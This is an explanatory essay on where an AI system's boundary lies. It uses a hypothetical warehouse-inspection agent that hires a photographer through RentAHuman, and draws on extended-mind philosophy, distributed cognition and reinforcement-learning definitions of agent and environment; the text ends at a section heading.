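# Are people part of AI systems? Where an artificial intelligence begins and ends

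## The question and the main answers

The question is what belongs to an artificial intelligence (AI) system and what merely surrounds it. The answer seems easy for a chess program on a single computer. Many current systems are harder to delimit because they work through other software, company procedures, communication networks and people, some of whom take instructions from the software. In these systems, "the AI" might mean a trained neural network, the network and its tools, or everything including the people. Engineers, social scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about which, and the choice affects what a safety test has to cover and who pays when something goes wrong.

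### Models, tools, AI agents and copies

A *model* is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted, and the design for computing with them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reached roughly this definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or something close to it, but only 43 of an AI model. To decide whether a component is part of the model, they check whether it consists of trained parameters, as the weights do. The standing instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation do not, and neither does a database that the software searches while it answers. Both are part of the *AI system*, which is one or more models with an interface to the world and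 whatever else connects them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components.

Where the line around an AI system is drawn can matter in court. Sun and colleagues cite AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers, not the underlying model, because system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

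A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops, as in an ordinary exchange of question and answer. *Tools* let it do more, such as browse the web, store information in a memory file, operate a computer or send a payment. An *AI agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model does the planning, and software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and the results into new input. Further software, called the scaffold, gives access to particular tools and services.

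An AI agent can also start *copies* of itself, which are further runs of the same model, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that divide a complex task among copies of themselves and recombine the results. The copies have identical weights, but one copy has no access to what another has found unless something passes the information along.

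### The warehouse case

A manager wants to know the condition of a distant warehouse he has never seen, and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent plans the work and splits it among copies of itself. One copy goes through the maintenance records, another lists what an inspection should cover, and another writes a task description and posts it on a website where people offer their time for hire. A local photographer takes the job, spends an hour in the building and uploads pictures of the roof, doors and shelving. The copies examine the pictures, and the agent merges their notes into a report. The manager reads and approves the report, which the photographer never sees. What is the intelligent system here?

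RentAHuman is one such website. *Rentahuman*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes it as a marketplace where AI agents coordinate and pay people for real-world work, such as taking photographs inside shops. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and software searches for them, books them and pays them from its own digital wallet.

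It is less clear how often an AI agent does the hiring. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined the public listings that searches returned on May 31, 2026, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Of 779 listings that advertised a task, 48.5% required action in the physical world and 37.1% asked for photographs as proof, so each part of the photographer's errand is common there. But only 72 of the listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, while 676 had a human label. YeckehZaare notes that these labels, which come from users or the platforms, cannot show who designed or supervised a task. A person may be behind a "bot" listing, and software may have written a "human" one. The audit also covers advertisements rather than finished jobs, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. It is good evidence that people post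 such tasks, but weak evidence of how many inspections like the one in the example take place.

### Three questions in one

"What is the intelligent system here?" is at least three questions, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from answering one and assuming that this settles the others.

One question is whether the photographer is part of the system, meaning that they help make up its working rather than only affect it from outside. Official definitions support both answers. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators have adapted, described an AI system as sensors, actuators (the components that act on the world) and the logic between them, and its diagram allowed sensors and actuators to be human. Sun and colleagues apply this description to a program that scores loan applicants. The bank staff who grant or refuse the loan are then the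 actuator, and the system is a hybrid of person and machine. By the same reasoning the photographer is a sensor, and so part of the system. The OECD's 2024 wording, however, describes a machine-based system that works from "the input it receives", and Sun and colleagues take this to imply that inputs come from outside. On that reading the pictures are input and the photographer is outside the system, even though the events at the warehouse are the same.

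Another question is about *agency*. The word *agent* on its own means anything whose behavior is well explained and predicted by saying that it pursues goals. People are agents in this sense, and perhaps companies are. An "AI agent" is a kind of software, and whether a particular one is also an agent in the wider sense is an open question. Saying that the warehouse agent "plans" and "hires" describes what the program does without settling that question. There may also be more than one agent involved, since the photographer wants a fee and the company wants its stock kept dry.

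The last question is who *answers* for the result. Suppose the pictures don't show a damp patch, the report describes the roof as sound, and rain ruins the stock, or the task description requires the photographer to climb an unsafe ladder. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system recognises the hiring party on RentAHuman as a person, which leaves open whom an injured photographer could sue. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists liability for an agent's unlawful or dangerous brief among the unsolved problems of such marketplaces. The OECD states that its 2024 definition of an AI system intentionally leaves liability aside, so that definition does not settle the question.

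What belongs to the system, who the agent is, and who is responsible for the outcome can have different answers. Someone might hold that the photographer is part of the system, since the inspection can't happen without the pictures; that the AI agent is the agent in the case, since its plan explains nearly every step; and that the company is responsible, since its manager ordered the job and approved the report. A second person could agree that the company is liable but see the photographer as an outside supplier, the software as office equipment, and the company as the only agent that matters. A third might put the photographer outside the system and still blame the photographer for sending pictures of the wrong building. Each of these positions is consistent. Similarly, in ordinary business, a delivery van is part of a haulage firm's operation but isn't held responsible for anything, and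 an outside accountant may well have to answer for false accounts despite not being part of the firm.

The questions are still related. If the AI agent chose the ladder against the manager's instructions, that bears on both agency and blame. But an answer to one question doesn't by itself settle another. For example, the fact that a person approved the report doesn't show that the person was the intelligence behind it.

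### Degrees of integration

The photographer's hour in the warehouse is one of several ways a person can be connected to AI. The loosest connection is occasional use, as when somebody asks a chatbot to translate a letter and then forgets about it. A person who relies on AI daily drafts, plans and looks things up through it, and would work noticeably worse without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI in their daily lives at almost a billion, and cites early evidence that reliance can encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. The manager who approves the warehouse report may have that habit. A person can also work inside an AI-run process, where software assigns the task and collects the result. A brain implant that exchanges signals with a computer would be the closest connection.

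These cases differ in more than one way, so they do not form a single scale on which the person is absorbed a little more at each step. In daily reliance the person depends on the machine, while the warehouse process cannot finish without somebody on the spot. Any competent local with a camera would do, though, and the photographer may not otherwise use AI. An implant is closely connected to its owner's body, but the owner might switch it on only once a week.

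### Two early accounts: Licklider and Vinge

The direction of dependence already interested the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed coupling brains and computers so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". In biology, symbiosis means that two unlike organisms live in close union, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it and feeds on it. Licklider's motive was practical. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and making figures comparable. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one. Computers could take over that clerical work, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

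Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. In "humanly extended machines", the designers aimed for full automation and fell short, so the remaining people do what the designers could not feasibly automate and are "there more to help than to be helped". The photographer fits this second description closely. The manager, who sets the goal and judges the report, is more like the human partner Licklider hoped for, so a single inspection can involve both relations.

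Two of Licklider's remarks in the paper make it hard to draw a clean line around the machine. He expected that human and mechanical contributions would often blend so completely that analysis could hardly separate them. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the brain at most of its functions, and he treated symbiosis as a long interim whose productive years might number "10 or 500".

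The later debate took the term "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The singularity is the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. Evans and colleagues, who cite the essay for the term, complain that people have for decades imagined this event as the rise of a single titanic mind.

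Vinge's own list was wider, with four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of which include ordinary computer users. In one, large computer networks, together "with their associated users", might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. In the other, the interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users themselves superhumanly intelligent. The remaining two routes are computers that reach superhuman intelligence by themselves and biological improvement of the human intellect.

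Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as Intelligence Amplification and thought them very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems for human intelligence. The suggested projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and office groups regarded as a "combination organism". Vinge thought the Internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, might bring on the singularity before anything else on the list, but was more cautious about direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, but a connection to the optic nerve at about a million bits per second would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Vinge had also hoped to find that amplification was clearly the safer path, but did not report finding this.

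All of this is untested conjecture, but Vinge's essay contains an early suggestion that the bandwidth of a connection, meaning how much information it carries in a given time, might distinguish self from others. By that rule, a photographer who uploads one batch of pictures is outside the system, while a person with a fast enough implant might be part of it.

### Three views

Current answers to the question fall roughly into three camps.

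According to the *separate-agent view*, advanced AI systems are agents distinct from the people around them. This fits a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, the intelligent thing in the warehouse is the AI agent with its copies, and the photographer is a part of the environment that the agent uses.

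Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) put forward the *social-technology view* in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. On this view, large models are a means of organising human knowledge and relations, as print, markets and bureaucracies are. If so, the manager is using the model to draw on what many surveyors, builders and clerks wrote, and the intelligent agents in the story are people, including writers who have never heard of the warehouse.

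Evans and colleagues defend the *distributed view*, that general intelligence will belong to networks of AI systems and people and not to any single system. A related idea is patchwork AGI, in which artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) arises from many narrower agents, none of which has it alone. Someone who holds the distributed view would study the whole arrangement, including the manager and the photographer.

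The camps overlap somewhat. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote both the social-technology paper and the distributed one. The two views are consistent, because one can regard today's models as a technology for using other people's knowledge and also expect general intelligence, if it appears, to appear in the societies that form around those models.

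## When a tool or a person counts as part of a thinking system

We need a rule for telling a system's parts from its surroundings to decide whether the photographer is part of the intelligent system that inspects the warehouse. Philosophers debated such a rule long before software could hire people. They began with the opposite case, in which the thinker is a person and the possible part is an object.

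### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the head. The claim was controversial, and the two philosophers noted in a footnote that they were listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis".

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, where a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. The player can turn the shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They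 think the implant's work is clearly part of the player's thinking. But the button gives the player the same computation. The obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and whether that matters is the question in dispute.

The rule they draw from this is the *parity principle*. Some part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive (belonging to thinking, remembering or perceiving) were it done in the head. The principle implies that pressing the button and rotating the shape with the implant either both count as thinking or both don't, but we need a further reason to decide which. Someone who is sure that pressing a button isn't thinking can conclude that the implant's rotation isn't thinking either.

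Clark and Chalmers also wanted to show that beliefs, and not only processes, can lie partly outside the body. The argument goes like this:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this about the address even before she called it to mind, since most of what anyone believes sits unattended in memory.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays. It is there when the person needs it, and it guides what the person does.
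3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook entry plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga.
4. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief was on paper.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto only believes the address is in the notebook and learns where the museum is by reading it. They reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, like explaining Inga's walks by her beliefs about her own memory. They also describe a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there to find it. They are less sure that people ordinarily use the word "belief" this way, and say it *ought*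 to cover Otto's case because the wider notion explains more. Their conclusion is therefore partly a proposal about how to use a word, which a reader can reject even after following every step of the argument.

Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets three conditions: he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers add that Otto consciously accepted each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they doubt that belief requires this. The notebook still qualifies if Otto is briefly without it, such as when he showers, just as Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. A guidebook he consulted once would be a much weaker candidate, and cases in between may have no definite answer.

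Clark and Chalmers also thought another person could be part of someone's thinking system. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favorite meals. A high degree of "trust, reliance, and accessibility" matters most in such cases.

### The crew as the unit

Otto's belief still belongs to one person. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes a case with no single owner, navigation on a US Navy ship, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Close to land, sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and report the bearings by telephone. A colleague writes the numbers in a log, and another draws each bearing as a line on a chart, where the lines cross at the ship's position. The crew repeats this every few minutes, and a sailor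 can take bearings well with only a rough idea of what happens to the numbers. Drawing two lines on the chart also replaces a calculation that few people could do in their heads.

Hutchins treats the crew and its instruments together as the system that works out the ship's position. This approach is known as distributed cognition. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, extended-mind theorists ask when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while researchers of distributed cognition ask how cognitive work is divided among people, artifacts and established practices.

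If the system is everything needed to get the job done, the photographer is part of it. The inspection needs the manager, the AI agent with its copies, the hiring website and the photographer, so all of them belong to the system. They form what could be called a *mixed system*, an arrangement in which people and AI systems do a job together. But this is a weak claim, because it leaves open whether the photographer is part of *the AI agent*, in the way that the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto, or simply its colleague.

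### Affecting a process and being part of it

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing causes with parts. They joked that, by the same reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, and he would think less well without it, but the same is true of oxygen, and nobody supposes that the air in the room is part of his mind.

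*Human-Extended Machine Cognition* (2018), by the Southampton researcher Paul Smart, describes Adams and Aizawa's account of what makes a process cognitive. They hold that cognition involves *nonderived content*, meaning representations whose meaning does not depend on convention. The ink in the notebook means 53rd Street only because readers of English treat it that way, whereas Inga's brain states supposedly mean what they do without any such agreement. Adams and Aizawa conclude that cognition does in fact take place only in brains, but not that this is logically necessary.

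Robert Rupert offers a milder alternative, *embedded cognition*, which holds that thinking depends very heavily on props outside the body but that the props are not part of it. In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) cites Clark's opinion that one needn't choose between the extended and embedded perspectives, because each reveals features that the other obscures.

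Clark has answered the pencil joke by pointing out that a single neuron doesn't think that two and two make four either. A part of a thinking system need not itself think. The claim is that Otto and the notebook together form a system that has beliefs, not that the notebook has any. Similarly, if only some parts of a system must have nonderived content, Otto's brain supplies enough for the whole.

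These replies seem to answer the charge of simple confusion. The conditions in the 1998 paper require much more than a causal effect, and oxygen doesn't meet them, since it carries no information about museums and Otto never consults it. The replies are weaker against Rupert. Every fact about Otto's dependence on the notebook is compatible with saying that he relies on something outside him, and no foreseeable experiment would decide between that description and one in which the notebook is part of his mind. The dispute still leaves a workable minimum condition, which is that a part of a thinking system must at least carry out some step of the thinking while the thinking is going on.

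### Chatbots, personal agents and brain implants

A chatbot that someone uses once to translate a letter fails the condition of constant access, like the tourist's guidebook. For a heavy daily user, the chatbot meets the conditions of access and ease, so whether it counts as part of the user's thinking depends on trust. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers guessed that the Internet would fail several of the conditions except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but such people are more common today.

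Under the trust condition, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind only if he automatically accepts what it contains. Researchers on automation bias warn against this kind of acceptance. A chatbot meets the condition for a user who never checks its answers, but not for one who checks them all. Counting as part of someone's mind therefore doesn't show that a tool is good for them.

Another difficulty is that a chatbot composes its answers when asked, whereas Otto wrote his entries himself. If past acceptance isn't required for belief, a user who trusted the chatbot enough would already believe whatever it was going to say, even about subjects the user had never thought about. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle about whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it, and they decline to give a general answer. The chatbot seems more like the Tetris button. It can be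 part of the user's reasoning during the exchange, but it doesn't add standing beliefs.

A personal AI agent that keeps a record of its user's appointments, allergies and past decisions is a stronger case. The user supplied and accepted those facts, looks them up constantly and acts on them without questioning them, so the record meets even the condition that Clark and Chalmers thought optional. Downes (2025), a blog on learning and technology, quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. Clark expects people to "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." According to New Scientist, he also worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could make these services unavailable. On the 1998 account, a brief outage would be like sleep, while a permanent one would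 be closer to an injury than to the loss of a possession.

But the memory file is only part of the agent. The supplier can replace the model overnight, whereas normally only Otto writes in his notebook. (Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in.) The agent may also book and pay for a flight without consulting anyone, while the notebook cannot act on its own. One could reasonably count the memory file as part of the user, but not the software that acts on it.

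If Clark and Chalmers are right that location doesn't matter, a brain implant isn't part of its owner's thinking system just because it is inside the head, though people tend to assume it is. An implant that suppresses a tremor, for example, does no remembering or reasoning. An implant that connects its owner to a remote AI model does little more than carry signals, and the conditions of access, ease and trust apply to the model, just as they would if the owner used a phone.

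An example from Clark and Chalmers also counts against Vinge's idea that bandwidth might separate self from others. Inga's friend Lucy has a memory that is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She retrieves things less efficiently, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can recall the address without a struggle. So something can be part of the mind despite a slow link, and a fast link isn't enough if what it carries plays no role in what the person thinks or does.

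Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, go well beyond these case-by-case verdicts and want researchers to model AI as a working component of individual human cognition, because it now helps to steer attention, frame choices and form judgments, often before conscious deliberation. Safety would then depend on how people and software regulate each other, and tighter control of the software alone would leave many failures unaddressed. Their examples range from neurofeedback and brain-computer interfaces that detect and alter brain states to support attention, to listeners who accept Spotify's yearly summary of their music as self-knowledge.

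Rupert could accept nearly all of this evidence, since it shows that software changes how people think, not that the software is part of the thinker. The measures that Gutoreva and colleagues propose would not distinguish the two either. One is the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI system's over repeated interactions, which is roughly how well one series predicts the other. But two strangers' decisions may also predict each other if both read the same newspaper. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that claims developed mainly from chatbots may not hold for AI agents. They are more persuasive about the practical risk of *unstructured delegation*, in which people hand over the evaluation as well as the routine work and gradually lose the ability to notice mistakes.

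### Can a person be part of a machine?

If a notebook can be part of Otto, it's hard to see why a person could not be part of a machine. Smart develops this reversal in the 2018 paper. Something is part of a thinking system because of the job it does there, whatever it is made of. People can do such jobs for devices, just as devices can for people, so a machine's thinking may sometimes include people. People can be included even though they have minds of their own, because Clark and Chalmers had already allowed that a spouse or a waiter could be part of someone else's mind. Smart's argument adds the assumption that the thinking can belong to a machine.

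Smart supports the argument with two examples. A person might take over one subroutine of a computer system that performs some intelligent task, working at the same speed and producing the same outputs. If a back-up processor had taken over instead, everyone would count it as part of the system. The person does exactly what the processor would have done, which suggests that the person is part of the system too.

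The other example, Galaxy Zoo, is a real website where volunteers sort galaxies by shape from telescope images. Suppose computer vision improves until software can do all the sorting. Few people would deny that the software is then part of the system that classifies galaxies. Smart argues that the volunteers were part of that system before, because the task hasn't changed.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks. A company can replace a payroll clerk with a program, but this hardly shows that the clerk used to be part of a computer. It shows that the clerk did a job, not whether the job belonged to a machine, the company or the clerk. Smart sees the problem and adds a condition about control. A mixture of people and technology must carry out a cognitive process, and the technology must also do most of the work of setting up, monitoring and coordinating the loop that runs through the people.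 Otherwise the machine is extending the people. Smart calls this added condition perhaps the most problematic one for the thesis.

Adams and Aizawa's demand for nonderived content has an odd consequence here. A machine might fail it on its own and pass it once people join the loop, because the people's brains supply the content, as Smart points out. A critic will naturally say that in that case the people are doing the thinking and the machine is passing messages between them. (Whether a system built partly out of people could understand anything itself, as in John Searle's story of a man in a room who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols, is a further question.)

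A small software experiment shows how hard it can be to say who is extending whom. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a chatbot they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model along with the question. The arrangement resembles Otto and his notebook. Without the passages, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name.

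Yet the paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the application fetches the passages for the model. The application also calls the model and receives the answer, so one could equally well say that the model is part of the application. A footnote attributes this view to the lead author and adds that the three authors do not all agree on how much it matters. The problem is smaller in newer designs, where the model itself controls when to search. Smart and colleagues expect it not to apply to AI agents that call outside services by themselves.

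The warehouse agent is a system of that newer kind. The agent itself called on the photographer, so by the test of who calls on whom, the photographer is part of its inspection. But the same test applies to the manager, who started the task by calling on the agent and received the report at the end. If the photographer extends the agent, then the agent extends the manager, and the test gives no reason to draw the system's boundary at the machine.

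The conditions for belief give a different result for the photographer. One visit is not constant access, and the agent will probably never deal with this person again. The photographer is therefore not a standing part of the agent, just as the guidebook is not a standing part of Otto. The argument can support the more modest claim that for an hour the photographer carried out a step in a process that software was running.

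### Labelling work, Mechanical Turk and RentAHuman

*Human computation* is a general term for having a program manage a task while people carry out some of the steps. How much these people become part of the machine depends a good deal on when they do their work.

People who label training data, for instance by marking damaged roofs in thousands of photographs, shape the model's weights. But they play no part when the model examines a new roof a year later. Clark and Chalmers distinguish between features that are in the loop now and features "dangling at the other end of a long causal chain", and past labelling is of the second kind. Like a teacher, who helps a pupil without becoming part of the pupil's mind, the labellers provide what Smart calls *scaffolding*, which is help that contributes to the development of an ability.

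People who leave traces that software uses later are a little closer to the process. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks pages by the links people have made, and Amazon and Netflix base recommendations on what other customers chose. Smart thinks these systems depend on people without including them, which makes them cases of embedded cognition. That seems right, since the customers were shopping for themselves and no program was waiting for their input. It also suggests caution about larger claims, such as the view Schneider (2024) defended in lectures at the University of Lisbon, that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. Supplying data to such a network would not alone make someone part of it in Smart's sense.

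Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, comes closer still. A program can post a small task there, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same shop, and carry on when the answer arrives. This fits Smart's conditions well, because the worker does a step of the processing while it is under way and software controls the loop. The worker's role may be permanent even though individual workers come and go. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call the hidden labor behind apparently automatic services *ghost work*. Where it exists, customers who think they are seeing what a machine can do are seeing what people and software do together.

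RentAHuman extends the idea to errands in the physical world. Software books people there through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other programs, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after the site opened.

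| RentAHuman on February 20, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
| Public listings | 303 |
| Places for workers in those listings | 12,049 |
| Applications from workers | 50,953 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings with no place filled | 35 |

There were nearly 1,800 registered workers for every listing, and about one place in forty had been filled. (The study also gives 295 as the number of *listings* filled at least in part, but that can't be right, since 218 of the 303 were still open or had been cancelled, and its own breakdown treats the 295 as places.) Requesters can close a listing by hand whether or not they hired anyone, which would explain the 35 "completed" jobs without a worker. By YeckehZaare's count at the end of May, requesters had cancelled more than half of the task listings. Both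 counts come from the site's first four months and show far more people looking for work than jobs done.

Much of the work that people did take up was promotion. Mehta and Deshkumar trace 194 of the 295 filled places to nine listings, most of them social-media campaigns that paid people for actions such as following an account. Somebody who follows an account for a dollar supplies no information and solves no problem, so there is hardly a thinking process for that person to be part of. Only the other 101 filled places could include errands like the photographer's.

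Software posted at least 99 of the 303 listings (52 through the API and 47 through MCP) from 28 accounts, though a person could have been directing it in any of these cases. The site labeled the poster as human in all 99, which is another reason to distrust the human labels that YeckehZaare counted.

### Four tests of being a mere part

A surgeon is part of an operating team, and in a looser sense so is the scalpel. People who dislike the thought of being part of a machine presumably imagine being a *mere* part, like the scalpel. There are at least four ways to tell whether someone is a mere part, and they lead to different conclusions.

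One possible test is whether the person or tool sets the goal. Licklider reserved setting goals for people, and Gutoreva and colleagues do too. The manager passes, since the inspection was his idea. The photographer fails because the description they work from was written by software. The warehouse agent also fails, because it chose the intermediate steps but not the purpose, and so does the sailor who takes bearings on Hutchins's ship. The test usefully identifies the person in charge, but it puts everyone and everything else in one group, from the first officer to the telephone.

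*Who can refuse?* Otto's notebook can't, but the photographer can see the ladder and turn down the job. This distinguishes a person from a component, however employment law treats the arrangement. The importance of the difference depends on whether the work can go ahead without that person. The median RentAHuman listing in February had 29 applications, so if one person refused, someone else would often take the pictures. But if the manager refuses to approve the report, it stays unapproved. The test does not separate people from software, since AI models also decline some requests.

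One possible test is whether a participant understands the whole task. The photographer knows the building but may not know what the pictures are for. The manager knows why the company wants the inspection but has never seen the roof. Each copy of the agent has one portion of the material, and the run that merges their notes has the widest view of the steps, if it can be said to understand them. In a large enough organisation nobody would pass this test, so it can't tell us which participants are merely parts. Understanding still matters for consent, because people cannot agree to a purpose that nobody has told them.

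*How easily could someone else take over?* Replaceability is a poor guide to who belongs to a system. The photographer is easy to replace, perhaps even with a drone. The company could also appoint another manager tomorrow, although somebody with authority would still have to approve the report. Smart's Galaxy Zoo argument counts the volunteers as parts because software could do the same work. But a part can also be hard to replace, as the heart is, and *GPT is all you need* (2025) proposes a "Hybrid AGI" in which human minds are "irreplaceable components" of a larger intelligence. Replaceability matters more for bargaining power and for how much weight a refusal carries.

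For that reason, refusal is probably the most informative of these tests, provided we consider what a refusal would change as well as whether it is allowed. By that standard, the photographer comes close to being a mere part of the inspection for an hour, while remaining a person with a fee to earn and other things to do that day. The manager's position is different as long as he reads the reports and sometimes sends one back, but if he approves them unread, a line of code could do his part of the job.

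## Where the line around an agent can be drawn

Deciding whether the photographer is part of the agent that inspected the warehouse requires first saying where that agent stops. Engineers who build learning systems face a more exact version of this problem, because they have to draw the line before they can do any of the mathematics.

### Agent and environment in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), calls the learner and decision maker the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent learns to choose actions that maximize its total reward over time. "Agent" here names a role in a calculation,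 and whatever fills it need not be an agent in the wider sense.

The book chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually fall outside the agent, as do a person's muscles and bones, so the line rarely matches the physical edge of the machine or body. The reward is also outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it, because the reward defines the task. The line marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", since an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still struggle with the task, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it.

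By this rule the photographer is outside the warehouse agent, because photographers can turn down a job. The hiring website is also outside, because it might reject the listing. Arguably, so is each copy, because the run that started it cannot control what it finds. This leaves very little inside the agent. The rule works well for stating a learning problem, but it would be a poor guide to what an investigator should examine after an accident.

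According to the chapter, the line can also move with the purpose. In a complicated robot, one agent may make high-level decisions that a lower-level agent receives as part of its surroundings. In an exercise about driving, the driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning force of the tires on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. The reader is left to decide whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control, much as a learner watches what the car does while an experienced driver simply turns left.

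### What changes when the line moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) works out which quantities in the theory depend on where the line is drawn. For example, programmers who train a neural network to play a video game from the screen usually shrink the image before passing it to the network. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The code and the program's behavior are the same either way. But the *optimal value* of an action, the total reward to expect after taking it and then playing as well as possible, will generally differ, because the full image may contain useful details that the small one lacks.

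The best possible result for a program that bets on simulated coin tosses depends on where the line is drawn. If the agent could in principle respond to the state of the random-number generator, the best possible player wins every bet. If the agent receives only the results of the tosses, the best possible player wins half its bets. A program that wins half its bets is therefore very poor by the first standard and perfect by the second. Jiang describes the extreme version of the first standard as competing with an omnipotent agent that knows the outcome of every random event in advance.

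The best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) and the best achievable result both depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn, but the average result of one fixed policy from a given starting point does not. Anyone can measure that average by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without deciding where the agent ends.

The same thing happens when people are involved. Suppose a company is choosing among ten suppliers, whose value to it ranges from 1 to 10. An AI system shortlists the suppliers worth 3 and 6, and a manager picks the one worth 6.

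| Line drawn around | What it could have chosen | Best possible | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 3 or 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The AI, if the manager always takes the better of two | Any two suppliers | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The manager and the AI together | Any supplier | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The company gets a supplier worth 6 in every row, and only the standard of comparison changes. If the manager had picked the supplier worth 3, he would have been 3 short and the pair 7 short. In general, the pair's shortfall is the sum of the shortlist's shortfall (10 minus the value of the best supplier on it) and the manager's (that value minus the value of his pick). A company that measures only the manager could therefore record perfect choices while the AI kept discarding the best suppliers.

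Drawing the line around the manager in this way always gives 0, and drawing it around the pair always gives 4. But "around the manager" alone doesn't specify whether he may send the shortlist back. If he may, the other eight suppliers were also available to him, and accepting the 6 may have been a mistake.

### Four conditions for being an agent

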